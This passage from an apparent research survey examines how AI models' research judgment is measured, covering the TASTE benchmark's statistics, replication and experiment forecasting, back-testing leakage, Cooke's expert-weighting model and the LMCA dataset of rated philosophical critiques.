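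Because the pairs share 50 proposals, the true uncertainty is larger. If a model gives every proposal a random score and always picks the higher one, a proposal A that happens to score highly will win most of its pairs. A will beat both of two other proposals one time in three, but would do so only one time in four if the two results were independent. The model's results on two pairs that share A therefore have a correlation of (1/3 − 1/4) / (1/4), or 1/3, provided the labels favour A in both pairs or in neither.

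Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. If each of them is always the better or always the worse of its pair, these repeats alone multiply the variance by

1 + (4 × 10 × 9 / 92) × 1/3 = 2.3

The standard error rises to 7.9 points, and the range of scores expected from guessing widens to 35–65%. Repeats among the other 46 proposals could raise the standard error to nearly 10 points. Baig and colleagues treat the pairs as independent and give each model a margin of about 10 points either way. That margin should probably be at least 15 points.

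The human estimate of 77% is too far above 50% to be luck, even with these larger errors, but the human lead over the best model is less certain. On the 52 pairs without any of the four most repeated proposals, human agreement is about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, a difference of roughly four pairs.

### Objections to the design

The researchers discussed the proposals before settling their scores, and the models did not. That discussion affected both the labels and the simulated human score. Before it, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of same-question pairs, although those included the many close calls that the filters later removed. A defender can reply that a reasoning model can already weigh both sides within its budget, and that a debate between copies would use the same computing power less efficiently. Fable 5's results fit this reply, but most of the other models gained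 little from longer reasoning. It is safer to conclude that the models did worse than researchers who had consulted a colleague. Comparing a model with a researcher working alone would require giving both the same 92 pairs.

The researchers also had only 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. In a separate comparison without discussion or confidence ratings, reviewers preferred model-written proposals to human-written ones about half the time, but they also agreed with each other only about half the time. Baig and colleagues concluded that the reviewers had needed more time and a discussion stage. Real selection may not be much more careful. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues secretly entered two model-written proposals in the first round of selection for the fellowship. Nobody noticed that a model had written them, and they came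 37th and last out of 74.

Baig and colleagues accept that ten researchers from two organisations may not represent the field. The researchers had six months to four years of experience in AI safety, and some rated topics outside their specialism, which the confidence filter is meant to correct. But that filter also gives more influence to people who are often confident. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and three supplied 79. For the most influential researcher, keeping only strongly held preferences after discussion raised agreement with the other pair from 59% to only 62%. A model's score on TASTE therefore depends heavily on how well it predicts a few people, though a wider group of researchers checked their labels.

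The filters also discard the contested cases, which may be where good judgment matters most. If the ten researchers shared the work evenly, they could have produced about 14,000 comparisons between proposals they had scored, but only 166 passed the filters for confidence and score gap. Baig and colleagues discard the rest deliberately, because the right answer is unclear when experts disagree, and marking a model wrong for siding with one of them would reveal little about its judgment. That is a good reason to leave contested cases out of the score, but it means a high score would not show that a model can judge them well. A low score would still be informative, since a model that often gets the clear cases wrong is unlikely to be a good guide to the hard ones. TASTE also scores a model on how well it predicts experts' judgments, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose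 marks for correctly disagreeing with them.

The pool may also be unusually hard for models to judge. Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and helped discard the ones it judged weakest, so the remaining proposals differ less in the qualities it judges by. This is range restriction again, but it affects the model more than the human raters. On the 52 pairs without the most repeated proposals, Opus 4.6 scored 29%, well below chance, and other models that judge similarly could be at a similar disadvantage.

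### Two wider comparisons

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, avoided the problem of small samples. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the research puzzles in the scientists' own papers. More than 5,000 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings, scoring each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it.

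Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research then rated the hypotheses using the same instructions. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure. The models scored nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores hardly helped. They also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own; Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them average novelty scores of 6.67 and 4.36, respectively. All three models are much older than the best models in TASTE, so the exact figures are out of date.

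A correlation of 0.35 is also better than it sounds. If a single expert's rating has a reliability of 0.3, as at NeurIPS, even a judge who knew perfectly what experts' ratings have in common would have a correlation of √0.3, or about 0.55, with one expert. A second expert would have a correlation of 0.3 with the first.

Bao and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' preferences. In biology, its choice between two hypotheses matched the scientist's ratings 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. Existing models that directly compared two hypotheses scored between 53% and 61%. The result suggests that a model can learn a pattern in expert preferences from thousands of examples, but TASTE is far too small to supply that many.

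The trained model also exceeded a human benchmark of 61%, but that figure comes from a different task, conference reviewing. Bao and colleagues used 26,731 submissions to measure how often reviewers agreed about which of two was better. The figure is very close to the 60% that a reliability of 0.3 implies, but it doesn't show how well a second biologist would have predicted the first one's ratings. Those ratings also reflect more than judgments of quality. Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue any of the AI's hypotheses, regardless of how they rated them. A model trained to predict willingness could learn these habits along with whatever expertise the ratings contain.

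*Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) found much closer agreement. The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science, had collected ratings of 45 papers, with an average of 1.9 experts per paper. The researchers gave GPT-5 Pro the same papers and a single prompt based on the experts' guidelines. They compared its ratings with the experts' using rank correlation, which uses only the order of the papers, and ordinary correlation, which also uses the distances between scores.

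| Overall rating | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 Pro with the experts' average | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 Pro, adjusted for comparison with one expert | 0.44 | not given |

After the adjustment, GPT-5 Pro's ranking of the papers agreed with an expert's about as well as another expert's did. It did worse on ordinary correlation, probably because it rated the best and worst papers closer to the middle, and extreme papers strongly affect that measure. The samples are small, so the 95% interval for the agreement between experts is wide, from 0.13 to 0.66. GPT-5 Pro may also have seen some of the papers, or discussions of them, in training.

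Klotzbücher et al. and Baig et al. tested different kinds of judgment, which may explain much of the gap in their results. A finished paper contains methods and results that a reader can check, and economics has a large public record of what its experts value. A 250-word proposal omits most of that information, and all the proposals in TASTE came from one model and passed through the same filters. GPT-5 Pro's success is therefore weak evidence that a model could choose between safety proposals.

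### How many raters and how many items

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, used simulations to study whether a test should have more items or more raters per item. They found that the usual one to five raters are often too few, and that capturing the range of human opinion often takes more than ten. If the test scores a model only against the majority verdict, extra items help more than extra raters. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough. Their data were judgments about offensive comments, chatbot safety and tweets about jobs, so these numbers may not apply to judgments about research.

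For research, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough estimate of how many ratings to average. If one rating has a reliability of 0.3, the average of seven independent ratings has a reliability of 0.75. TASTE's first-round ratings were much noisier. Raters agreed on 53% of pairs, which implies a reliability of about 0.09 if scores follow a bell curve. Reaching 0.75 would then take about 29 raters per proposal. That number is very uncertain, because a few percentage points more agreement would reduce it sharply, and a pool with larger differences in quality would need fewer raters.

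More raters would not fix the shortage of items. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses, a test needs about 200 unrelated pairs, or 400 proposals if none appears twice. Having seven experts rate each proposal, at ten minutes per rating, would take roughly 470 hours, compared with about 90 hours for the ratings behind TASTE.

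## Scoring judgment by later outcomes

Researchers can score judgment by asking a judge to predict the result of an experiment or replication, then checking the prediction against what happens. A model therefore does not lose marks for correctly disagreeing with the experts. This approach treats good research judgment as accurate prediction, so reputation counts only if it goes with accuracy. It only works for questions that can be answered within a reasonable time, so its supporters have to assume that skill on those questions carries over to open safety questions.

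### The Brier score

Forecasts about research usually take the form of probabilities, and the usual way to score them is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose a judge gives two findings an 80% and a 60% chance of holding up, and only the first does. The two scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, which average 0.20, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes, so 0.25 is the score for knowing nothing. Exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. A judge who believes a finding has a 70% chance of holding up can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty.

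The score combines calibration and resolution. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the findings given a 70% chance hold up. They have good resolution if findings that hold up get higher forecasts than those that fail. In a field where half of all findings hold up, forecasting 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. Resolution is enough for a funder who only wants to rank proposals, but a laboratory deciding whether to trust a result without checking it also needs calibration.

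### Forecasting replications

A replication repeats a published study with new data. Large replication projects suit this kind of test because they publish their plans in advance, so forecasters can make predictions before the results come in. Some forecasters do this in a prediction market, where they trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates. If a contract pays $1, its price can be read as the market's estimate of the probability that the study will replicate.

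In 2015, Anna Dreber and colleagues gave researchers $100 each to trade on whether psychology studies would replicate in a project that was repeating them. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction that a study would replicate, the markets predicted 29 of 41 outcomes correctly. In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues ran markets on 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, which they repeated with samples about five times as large as the originals. Thirteen replicated, and the markets predicted 18 of the 21 outcomes correctly. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled these projects with two others. About half of the pooled findings replicated, so guessing would have been right about half the time. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports pooled accuracy of 73% for markets and 66% for surveys.

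DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded SCORE, the largest programme of this kind. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE sampled claims from 3,900 social science papers and tried to replicate findings from 164 of them. By the most common criterion, 49% succeeded. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares two ways of forecasting replication for 3,000 of the papers. One team ran markets and surveys, and the other held structured discussions much like the IDEA protocol. The researchers could check both methods against only 37 replications. Each method would rate a finding that replicated above one that did not about 76% of the time.

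| Findings | Markets right | Surveys or discussions right |
|---|---|---|
| 41 psychology studies (2015) | 71% | 58% |
| 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 86% | 86% |
| Four projects pooled, including the two above | 73% | 66% |
| 37 SCORE replications | 73% | 68% |
| 29 claims from COVID-19 preprints | 69% | 72% |

Researchers clearly know something about which findings will replicate, but much of that knowledge may come from the original study's p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if there were no real effect. The COVID-19 figures are from *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, in which the market organisers used this p-value to set each opening price. The opening prices were right for 22 of the 29 claims (76%), compared with 20 for the final prices and 21 for the survey. Such small differences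 mean little, but trading added no detectable accuracy. In the same study, structured groups of beginners classified 69% of claims correctly and groups of experienced participants 61%, which was not a significant difference either. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compared markets with a purely statistical forecast on 70 studies and found that the markets were too optimistic. A model could therefore forecast replications quite well by reading p-values and sample sizes, which is a useful skill but a small part of research judgment.

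SCORE's three machine systems learned to predict human assessments of replicability, but *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* reports that they could not tell replicable claims from the rest. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a three-round competition for such systems. Tyner's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* compares the replication rates of the claims that the systems rated highest and lowest.

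| Round | Claims scored | Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | Replicated, top-rated fifth | Replicated, bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points more than the bottom fifth | not given |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | about 78% | about 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

In the second round, the teams could train on the outcomes of the first. In the third round, resolution was similar but calibration was worse, with the claims the systems were most confident about replicating much less often than predicted. All these figures somewhat overstate performance, because they count only the model from each team that turned out to score best. The Center for Open Science wants scores consistently below 0.20 before it considers automated forecasting a viable way to evaluate research.

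Human traders have achieved a similar separation between findings that replicate and findings that don't. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, traders priced 41 experiments, and researchers then repeated the 12 with the highest prices and the 12 with the lowest. The replication rate was 83% for the high-priced experiments and 33% for the low-priced ones. Because the traders and the machines judged different claims, these results don't show which of them judges better.

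### Predicting new experiments

Forecasting new experiments is closer to research taste than forecasting replications, because every replication starts from a published positive result, while someone deciding what to try next has less evidence. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) paid online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes and tested 15 ways of motivating them. Before seeing the results, 208 academic experts forecast how each would do. The average of their forecasts was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual experts.

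DellaVigna and Pope found that citations, academic rank, field and experience of similar experiments did not correlate with an expert's accuracy. Experts had smaller errors than non-experts but were no better at ranking the treatments, which is what matters when choosing between them. Using signs such as effort and confidence, DellaVigna and Pope also identified a group of non-experts who forecast better than the experts. If the same holds in AI research, a developer who hires senior researchers as the human comparison may be setting a lower standard than it thinks. The average of a group's forecasts is much harder to beat.

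Human forecasts of new experiments can also fail. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, neither a prediction market nor a survey predicted well which of 22 new hypotheses in a DARPA social science programme the experiments would support, although only 39 people traded in the market.

In the natural sciences, *SciPredict* (2026) found that human experts correctly predicted about 20% of experimental outcomes and that some language models did slightly better. But the experts were better at judging which of their predictions were reliable. They were right on about 80% of the questions they considered most predictable and 5% of those they considered infeasible to predict, while the models showed no comparable ability. A laboratory could therefore skip some experiments whose outcomes the experts considered predictable. It could not do that with a model of similar average accuracy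 that was equally confident in every prediction.

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models and gave them more help. Its 116 tasks come from chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. In one, the agent ranks by yield 13 versions of a reaction that differ only in one additive. Agents had eight hours, a computer that could run simulations, and web access. On the 100 public tasks, the best agent's rankings had an average correlation of 0.478 with the measurements, and the worst agent's had 0.227. If the results follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.478 corresponds to choosing the better of two candidates about two thirds of the time.

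OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra typically took 4.8 times as long at its highest effort setting as at medium effort, but did not score higher. The agents' rankings agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), because the agents relied on the same simple rules of thumb. Anyone who took this agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been overconfident. Scores on the public tasks may be low partly because Tu and colleagues chose most of those tasks for their difficulty, judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's pilot results. They chose the 16 tasks from unpublished experiments without using model scores, and on these tasks 12 of the 13 agents did significantly better than random ranking.

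Noise in an experiment limits how accurately anyone can predict its result, and Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this limit for machine learning. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their earlier trial, given the previous experiments in each run, and divided each error by the typical change from one experiment to the next. Predicting that the last score would repeat gave an average error of 0.608. They estimated the smallest achievable error at 0.211 by repeating 24 experiments nine times each with new random settings. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two numbers. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of it by October 2030. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with simple rules, not human forecasters, so these figures don't show whether people would do better.

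### Choosing between research ideas

For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that the same conference paper had tested on the same benchmarks. They asked people and language models which method had done better on more of the benchmarks. Without special training, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose correctly about 52% of the time. After training on 6,000 older pairs, and with a tool for searching earlier papers, it chose correctly for about 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

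The human comparison used 45 harder pairs from language research. Five specialists judged each pair, each taking about nine minutes, and the majority was right about 22 pairs (48.9%). The trained system was right about 29 (64.4%). The difference is seven pairs, or about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of answers are unrelated, though Wen and colleagues call it a large margin. Choosing the best specialist for each topic after seeing the results raises the human score to 60%, which overstates what choosing in advance could have achieved.

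The specialists' individual answers matched the majority answer 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to agreement between conference reviewers. But each answer counts towards the majority it is compared with, so five people answering by coin toss would match their own majority 69% of the time. The specialists agreed only slightly more often than chance, and their majority was right about half of the time. If Wen and colleagues had used the majority's verdicts as the answer key, the scores would have measured almost nothing about the ability to tell which ideas work.

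A system could score well on such a test by simply picking the newer idea, because people usually publish a new method when it beats the old ones. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found their system about as accurate when the older idea had won. Attaching the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it either.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the earlier decision of whether a planned experiment can test its hypothesis at all. It uses 1,099 plans from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, with the results removed. The labels come from the conference reviewers' soundness scores, and the benchmark includes only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed and the average score was clearly high or low. The reviewers had read the whole paper, including the results, so the test resembles a forecast, but one of expert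 opinion.

Twelve language models approved, on average, 91.8% of the sound plans and 74.0% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject anything that was not clearly strong, they approved 36.2% of the sound plans and 19.9% of the unsound ones. The gap between the two approval rates was about 18 percentage points with the first instruction and 16 with the second, so the stricter instruction made the models approve fewer plans without making them better at telling sound plans from unsound ones.

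Twelve machine-learning researchers also judged 327 of the plans without seeing results. Their judgments can serve as a human baseline, although Ho and colleagues used them as a second set of labels. Going by the published percentages, the researchers rejected 191 of the 208 plans that the reviewers had found unsound (92%) and approved 69 of the 119 sound ones (58%), for an average of 75%. The best model on the same plans, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rejected 54% of the unsound plans and approved 83% of the sound ones, for an average of 69%. The researchers were somewhat better than the models at anticipating the reviewers' judgments, but they rejected 50 plans that the reviewers had considered sound. Some of these rejections were probably mistakes, but in other cases the researchers' doubts may have been reasonable until the results resolved them.

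### Citations and the popularity objection

Experiments seldom show whether an idea was important. Citations are the most convenient substitute, because they exist for millions of papers and come from the whole field. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited far more than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. The accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% that GPT-5.4 scored without special training. The Qwen3 model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were published after all the papers in its citation training.

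Some reported gains overstate the improvement in judgment. Tong and colleagues showed models each pair of papers in both orders and counted a model as right only if it chose the correct paper both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Their smallest model scored 5.3% before training, so it must often have chosen by position, and much of its rise to 61.9% came from no longer doing so.

Models have done much worse on a narrower set of papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all poor at ranking 38 papers by how quickly they gathered citations. The papers covered similar topics in training language models to reason, and each had at least 20 citations. The models saw only a description of each paper's main idea, without the results that an abstract usually includes. When Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the full introduction and methods, its ranking reached a correlation of 0.525. Ranking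 papers from such a narrow range is harder, but it is also closer to the choices that a research manager faces.

The main objection to citations is that they reward popularity and ease of reuse. Everyone who uses a dataset cites it, while a careful negative result may save many people a year of work and get no citations. One result from Tong and colleagues supports this objection. Their citation-trained judge also predicted which of two papers would get more online attention, with 86.3% accuracy. Important work may attract both citations and attention, but the judge may equally have learned to predict what gets noticed. The judge did not rely only on famous names. Training still improved its accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points when the papers in a pair shared an author and institution, or closely matched in topic. Those comparisons do little to control for fashion or ease of reuse.

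Outcome tests don't have to use citations. They can check whether one method beats another or whether a finding appears again in new data, and neither result depends on popularity. These outcomes are closer to the truth, though they are less clear-cut than they look. SCORE's researchers applied thirteen criteria for a successful replication and found success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the criterion (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) found that, at typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often do not contain enough information to determine whether the replication succeeded. Some of the forecasters' apparent mistakes are therefore errors in the labels used to score them. If one label in ten were wrong at random, a forecaster who was really right 79% of the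 time would score 73%.

Experimental outcomes also test a narrower kind of judgment. A forecaster can know which of two methods will win on a benchmark without knowing whether the benchmark matters. Citations reflect, though badly, what other researchers found useful. Experimental results are the better test of how well a model chooses experiments within an agreed project. Neither measure is enough by itself to test how well it chooses the project, and a model that did well on both would be more convincing than one that did well on only one.

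### Back-testing and leakage

Waiting for outcomes can take years. Back-testing is a faster method, in which the tester asks a model whose training data end on a known date about research that finished later. Every test pair that Wen and colleagues used includes at least one idea published after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data end. Back-testing fails if information about the answer reaches the model, a problem researchers call leakage.

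The model may have read the result in training, perhaps in a draft released before the publication date, or it may find it online. Wen and colleagues blocked papers published after the cutoff from their search tool. Tu and colleagues let agents use the web, so they removed identifying details from the tasks, kept the answers on a separate system, and required an agent to stop if it came across the source study. Agents that encountered identifying information about a study did not score detectably higher.

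The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. Wen and colleagues had a language model summarise each idea from the finished paper and told it to leave out the results, but a summary written with knowledge of the results may still describe the winning idea more favourably. The choice of questions can have the same effect. In 2025, Daniel Paleka and colleagues gave the example of a question about whether something will happen by a distant date. If a back-test has an answer before that date, the event must have happened, and a model can infer this without knowing the subject. A test built from published methods has a similar weakness, because failed methods mostly go unpublished.

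Testing on unpublished results is the best protection against leakage. Wen and colleagues tried their system on 35 ideas that other researchers had tested but never released, and it scored 63.6%, compared with 77% on the published pairs. Leakage could explain the drop, but so could harder questions or the small sample. In a 2024 working paper, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues found no such drop when GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the effects at 0.85 overall and at 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when its training ended. Good results are therefore not always due to leakage, but a tester can only find out by including some unpublished cases.

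Back-tests also expire, because newer models are trained on later data. Wen and colleagues had to leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its training data ran until November 2024, five months past their cutoff. More recent models have probably been trained on many of the papers in the test. A new set of questions also needs a new group of human experts, because the first group's score is weak evidence of how experts would do on different questions. Registering predictions before anyone runs the experiment avoids both leakage and expiry, but requires waiting for the results.

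### Cooke's classical model

Outcome tests usually end with a score. Roger Cooke's classical model, which he set out in 1991, uses the scores to decide how much weight each expert should get on questions that have no known answer. Analysts have applied it to volcanic eruptions and the melting of ice sheets, among other risks. It works in four steps:

1. The analyst prepares seed questions, usually ten or more, from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or soon will, and the experts do not.
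2. For each seed question and each question of real interest, every expert gives three numbers: a low value with a 5% chance that the truth lies below it, a middle value with a 50% chance, and a high value with a 95% chance.
3. The analyst scores each expert's answers to the seed questions for calibration and informativeness.
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a threshold, and averages the remaining experts' forecasts by weight.

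Calibration in this model is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Suppose there are 20 seed questions. An ideal expert would have one true answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. That expert scores 1. An overconfident expert whose ranges are too narrow might have 4, 6, 6 and 4. The score compares the observed shares s with the ideal shares p:

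D = 2 × 20 × sum of s × ln(s / p) = 12.4

A well-calibrated expert would get a D this large only about 0.6% of the time, so the calibration score is 0.006. Informativeness measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, which prevents people from scoring well by giving ranges so wide that they always contain the truth. The overconfident expert would have to be more than 160 times as informative as the ideal one to earn the same weight. Informativeness rarely varies by more than a few times between experts, so calibration mostly determines the weights.

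Weights will always look good on the questions used to set them, so a fair comparison uses questions the analyst held back. Robert Clemen did this in 2008 and found that Cooke's weights had no clear advantage over giving every expert equal weight. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the model on 33 more recent studies. They repeatedly set the weights from 80% of the seed questions and used them to predict the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on the product of calibration and informativeness. Their forecasts were about twice as informative but somewhat less well calibrated, so an analyst who cares mainly about avoiding overconfidence has less reason to prefer them.

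The model also assumes that some experts are consistently better than others, rather than just lucky. Cooke, Deniz Marti and Thomas Mazzuchi tested this in 2021 with data on 530 experts. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel to create imaginary experts whose differences were due only to chance. The real experts differed far more than the imaginary ones. Together with the findings of DellaVigna and Pope, this suggests that a record of accurate predictions is a better reason to trust an expert than seniority.

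An AI model could join such a panel and be weighted in the same way, since the calculation does not depend on who gives the answers. However, analysts would need to choose the seed questions more carefully. These often come from measurements that human experts are unlikely to remember, but a model may have memorised the dataset. It would then look perfectly calibrated on the seed questions and receive most of the weight on questions whose answers it could not have memorised.

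## Judging arguments and planted errors instead of verdicts

Experts who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is any good. Utilitarians think the right act is the one that does the most good overall, and many philosophers reject this. But if a utilitarian has limited the theory to finite worlds, both sides can see that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness doesn't apply. Some researchers therefore test judgment on individual arguments in a debate rather than on its verdict. They don't have to wait for an outcome, so they can apply the method directly to open safety questions.

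Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, defend this view for what they call conceptual questions. These have no accessible answer and no accepted method for finding one, but people can make progress on them by arguing. The defence needs two claims to be true. The first is that people can rate arguments with less dispute than conclusions, especially when they can see what each side has already said. The second is that good ratings of arguments help people reach conclusions. Cooper and colleagues point out that few great philosophical debates have ended, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important. This only weakly supports the first claim, because two people can agree that an argument is important and still disagree about whether it works.

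### The LMCA dataset

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is a dataset of texts that take a position, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques. Cooper and colleagues took most of the positions from books, blogs, magazines and students' philosophy coursework. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. The topics include AI safety, ethics, politics and decision theory (the study of rational choice), but *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* says that only a small minority of an early version concerned AI safety or decision theory.

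The dataset has grown since the paper, so results from 2025 and 2026 come from different collections.

| | Paper (September 2025) | Release of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position texts | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Expert ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |

Experts score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the expert estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
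| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | What share of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Centrality multiplied by strength measures how much damage a critique does. Suppose a position is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance, and that either would be enough for Z, so Z has a 75% chance. A critique that completely refutes X lowers the chance of Z by a third, to 50%. Its centrality is about 1/3 and its strength is 1, so it refutes about a third of the position. Experts often divide the damage differently between centrality and strength, so Cooper and colleagues compare only the products.

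They measure the distance between two sets of ratings with a weighted loss, in which each term is the absolute difference on that dimension:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

A loss of 0 means the ratings are identical, and the maximum loss is 1. If the expert rates a critique's clarity below 0.5, only the clarity and overall ratings count toward the loss, with equal weight, because nobody can reliably rate the strength of an argument they can't follow.

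A model can lower this loss without understanding any arguments, for example by learning that most critiques in the dataset are weak. Cooper and colleagues therefore also calculate a ranking error from pairs of critiques of the same position. The error for a pair is zero if the model ranks the critiques in the expert's order, the difference between the expert's two overall scores if it reverses them, and half that difference if it ties them. Reversing critiques that the expert scored 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02, which is sensible because the expert might have scored them the other way round on another day. In 2025 the best model, GPT-5, had an average ranking error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random scores.

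### A critique that fooled Claude Opus 4

Philosophers have long debated whether a claim about what ought to be can follow from claims about what is. One position text in LMCA offers a supposed proof that it can:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Whatever Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

According to the text, both premises only describe facts, while the conclusion is moral. One critique mistakenly replies that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who rejects all morality could accept it. The moral claim is in the second premise, which implies that Bertie ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks he ought to do. Another critique in the dataset makes this point. Three experts gave it overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1, and gave the mistaken critique 0, 0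 and 0.05.

Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique 0.9. It agreed with the experts that the critique attacks a central claim, is clear, keeps to one issue and has no dead weight, so those terms add nothing to the loss. Emery Cooper had given the critique 0 for strength, correctness and overall quality, where Opus 4 gave 0.9, 1 and 0.9. The loss against her ratings is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73

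Opus 4's average loss on the dataset was 0.242. Caspar Oesterheld gave the critique 0.2 for correctness, perhaps because it rightly grants that the argument is logically valid. The loss against his ratings is therefore 0.71. The two experts' ratings differ by only 0.02. An expert can see that the critique is aimed at the wrong premise without having a view on whether facts can imply values.

Cooper and colleagues describe this as one of Opus 4's largest mistakes, but typical in that the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing models examples of rated critiques prevented some such mistakes. Turning on extended reasoning made little difference, and Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check.

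### How closely the experts agreed

To test the ratings, Cooper and colleagues randomly chose 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four experts rated all 52, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23, each without seeing the others' scores. They then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours in two meetings, and further in writing. They were told to change a rating only because of an argument, not merely because others disagreed. The table gives the distance from the average of everyone's final ratings, measured by the loss formula.

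| Ratings | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Experts, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Experts, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

Each expert's own ratings are part of the final average, so the experts look closer to it than they should. Leaving out a person's own ratings would increase the distances after discussion by roughly a fifth to a third, to 0.09 at most. GPT-5 also took no part in the discussion, so a fairer comparison uses Cooper's first ratings as the standard. On the 209 critiques that Oesterheld also rated, his distance from her was 0.139 and GPT-5's was 0.208. Two other experts' distances from her were 0.151 and 0.159, and GPT-5's on the same critiques were 0.211 and 0.204. The experts were closer to one another than the best model of 2025 was to any of them, but not by a wide margin.

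Rechecking ratings before discussion also helped. Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 from the final average. Before the meetings she rechecked most of them alone, with ratings from AI judges to compare, which reduced the distance to 0.077. She thought rereading had helped much more than the AI judges. Some disagreement between experts is evidently carelessness that a second look removes, and a second look costs a test-maker less than a day of meetings.

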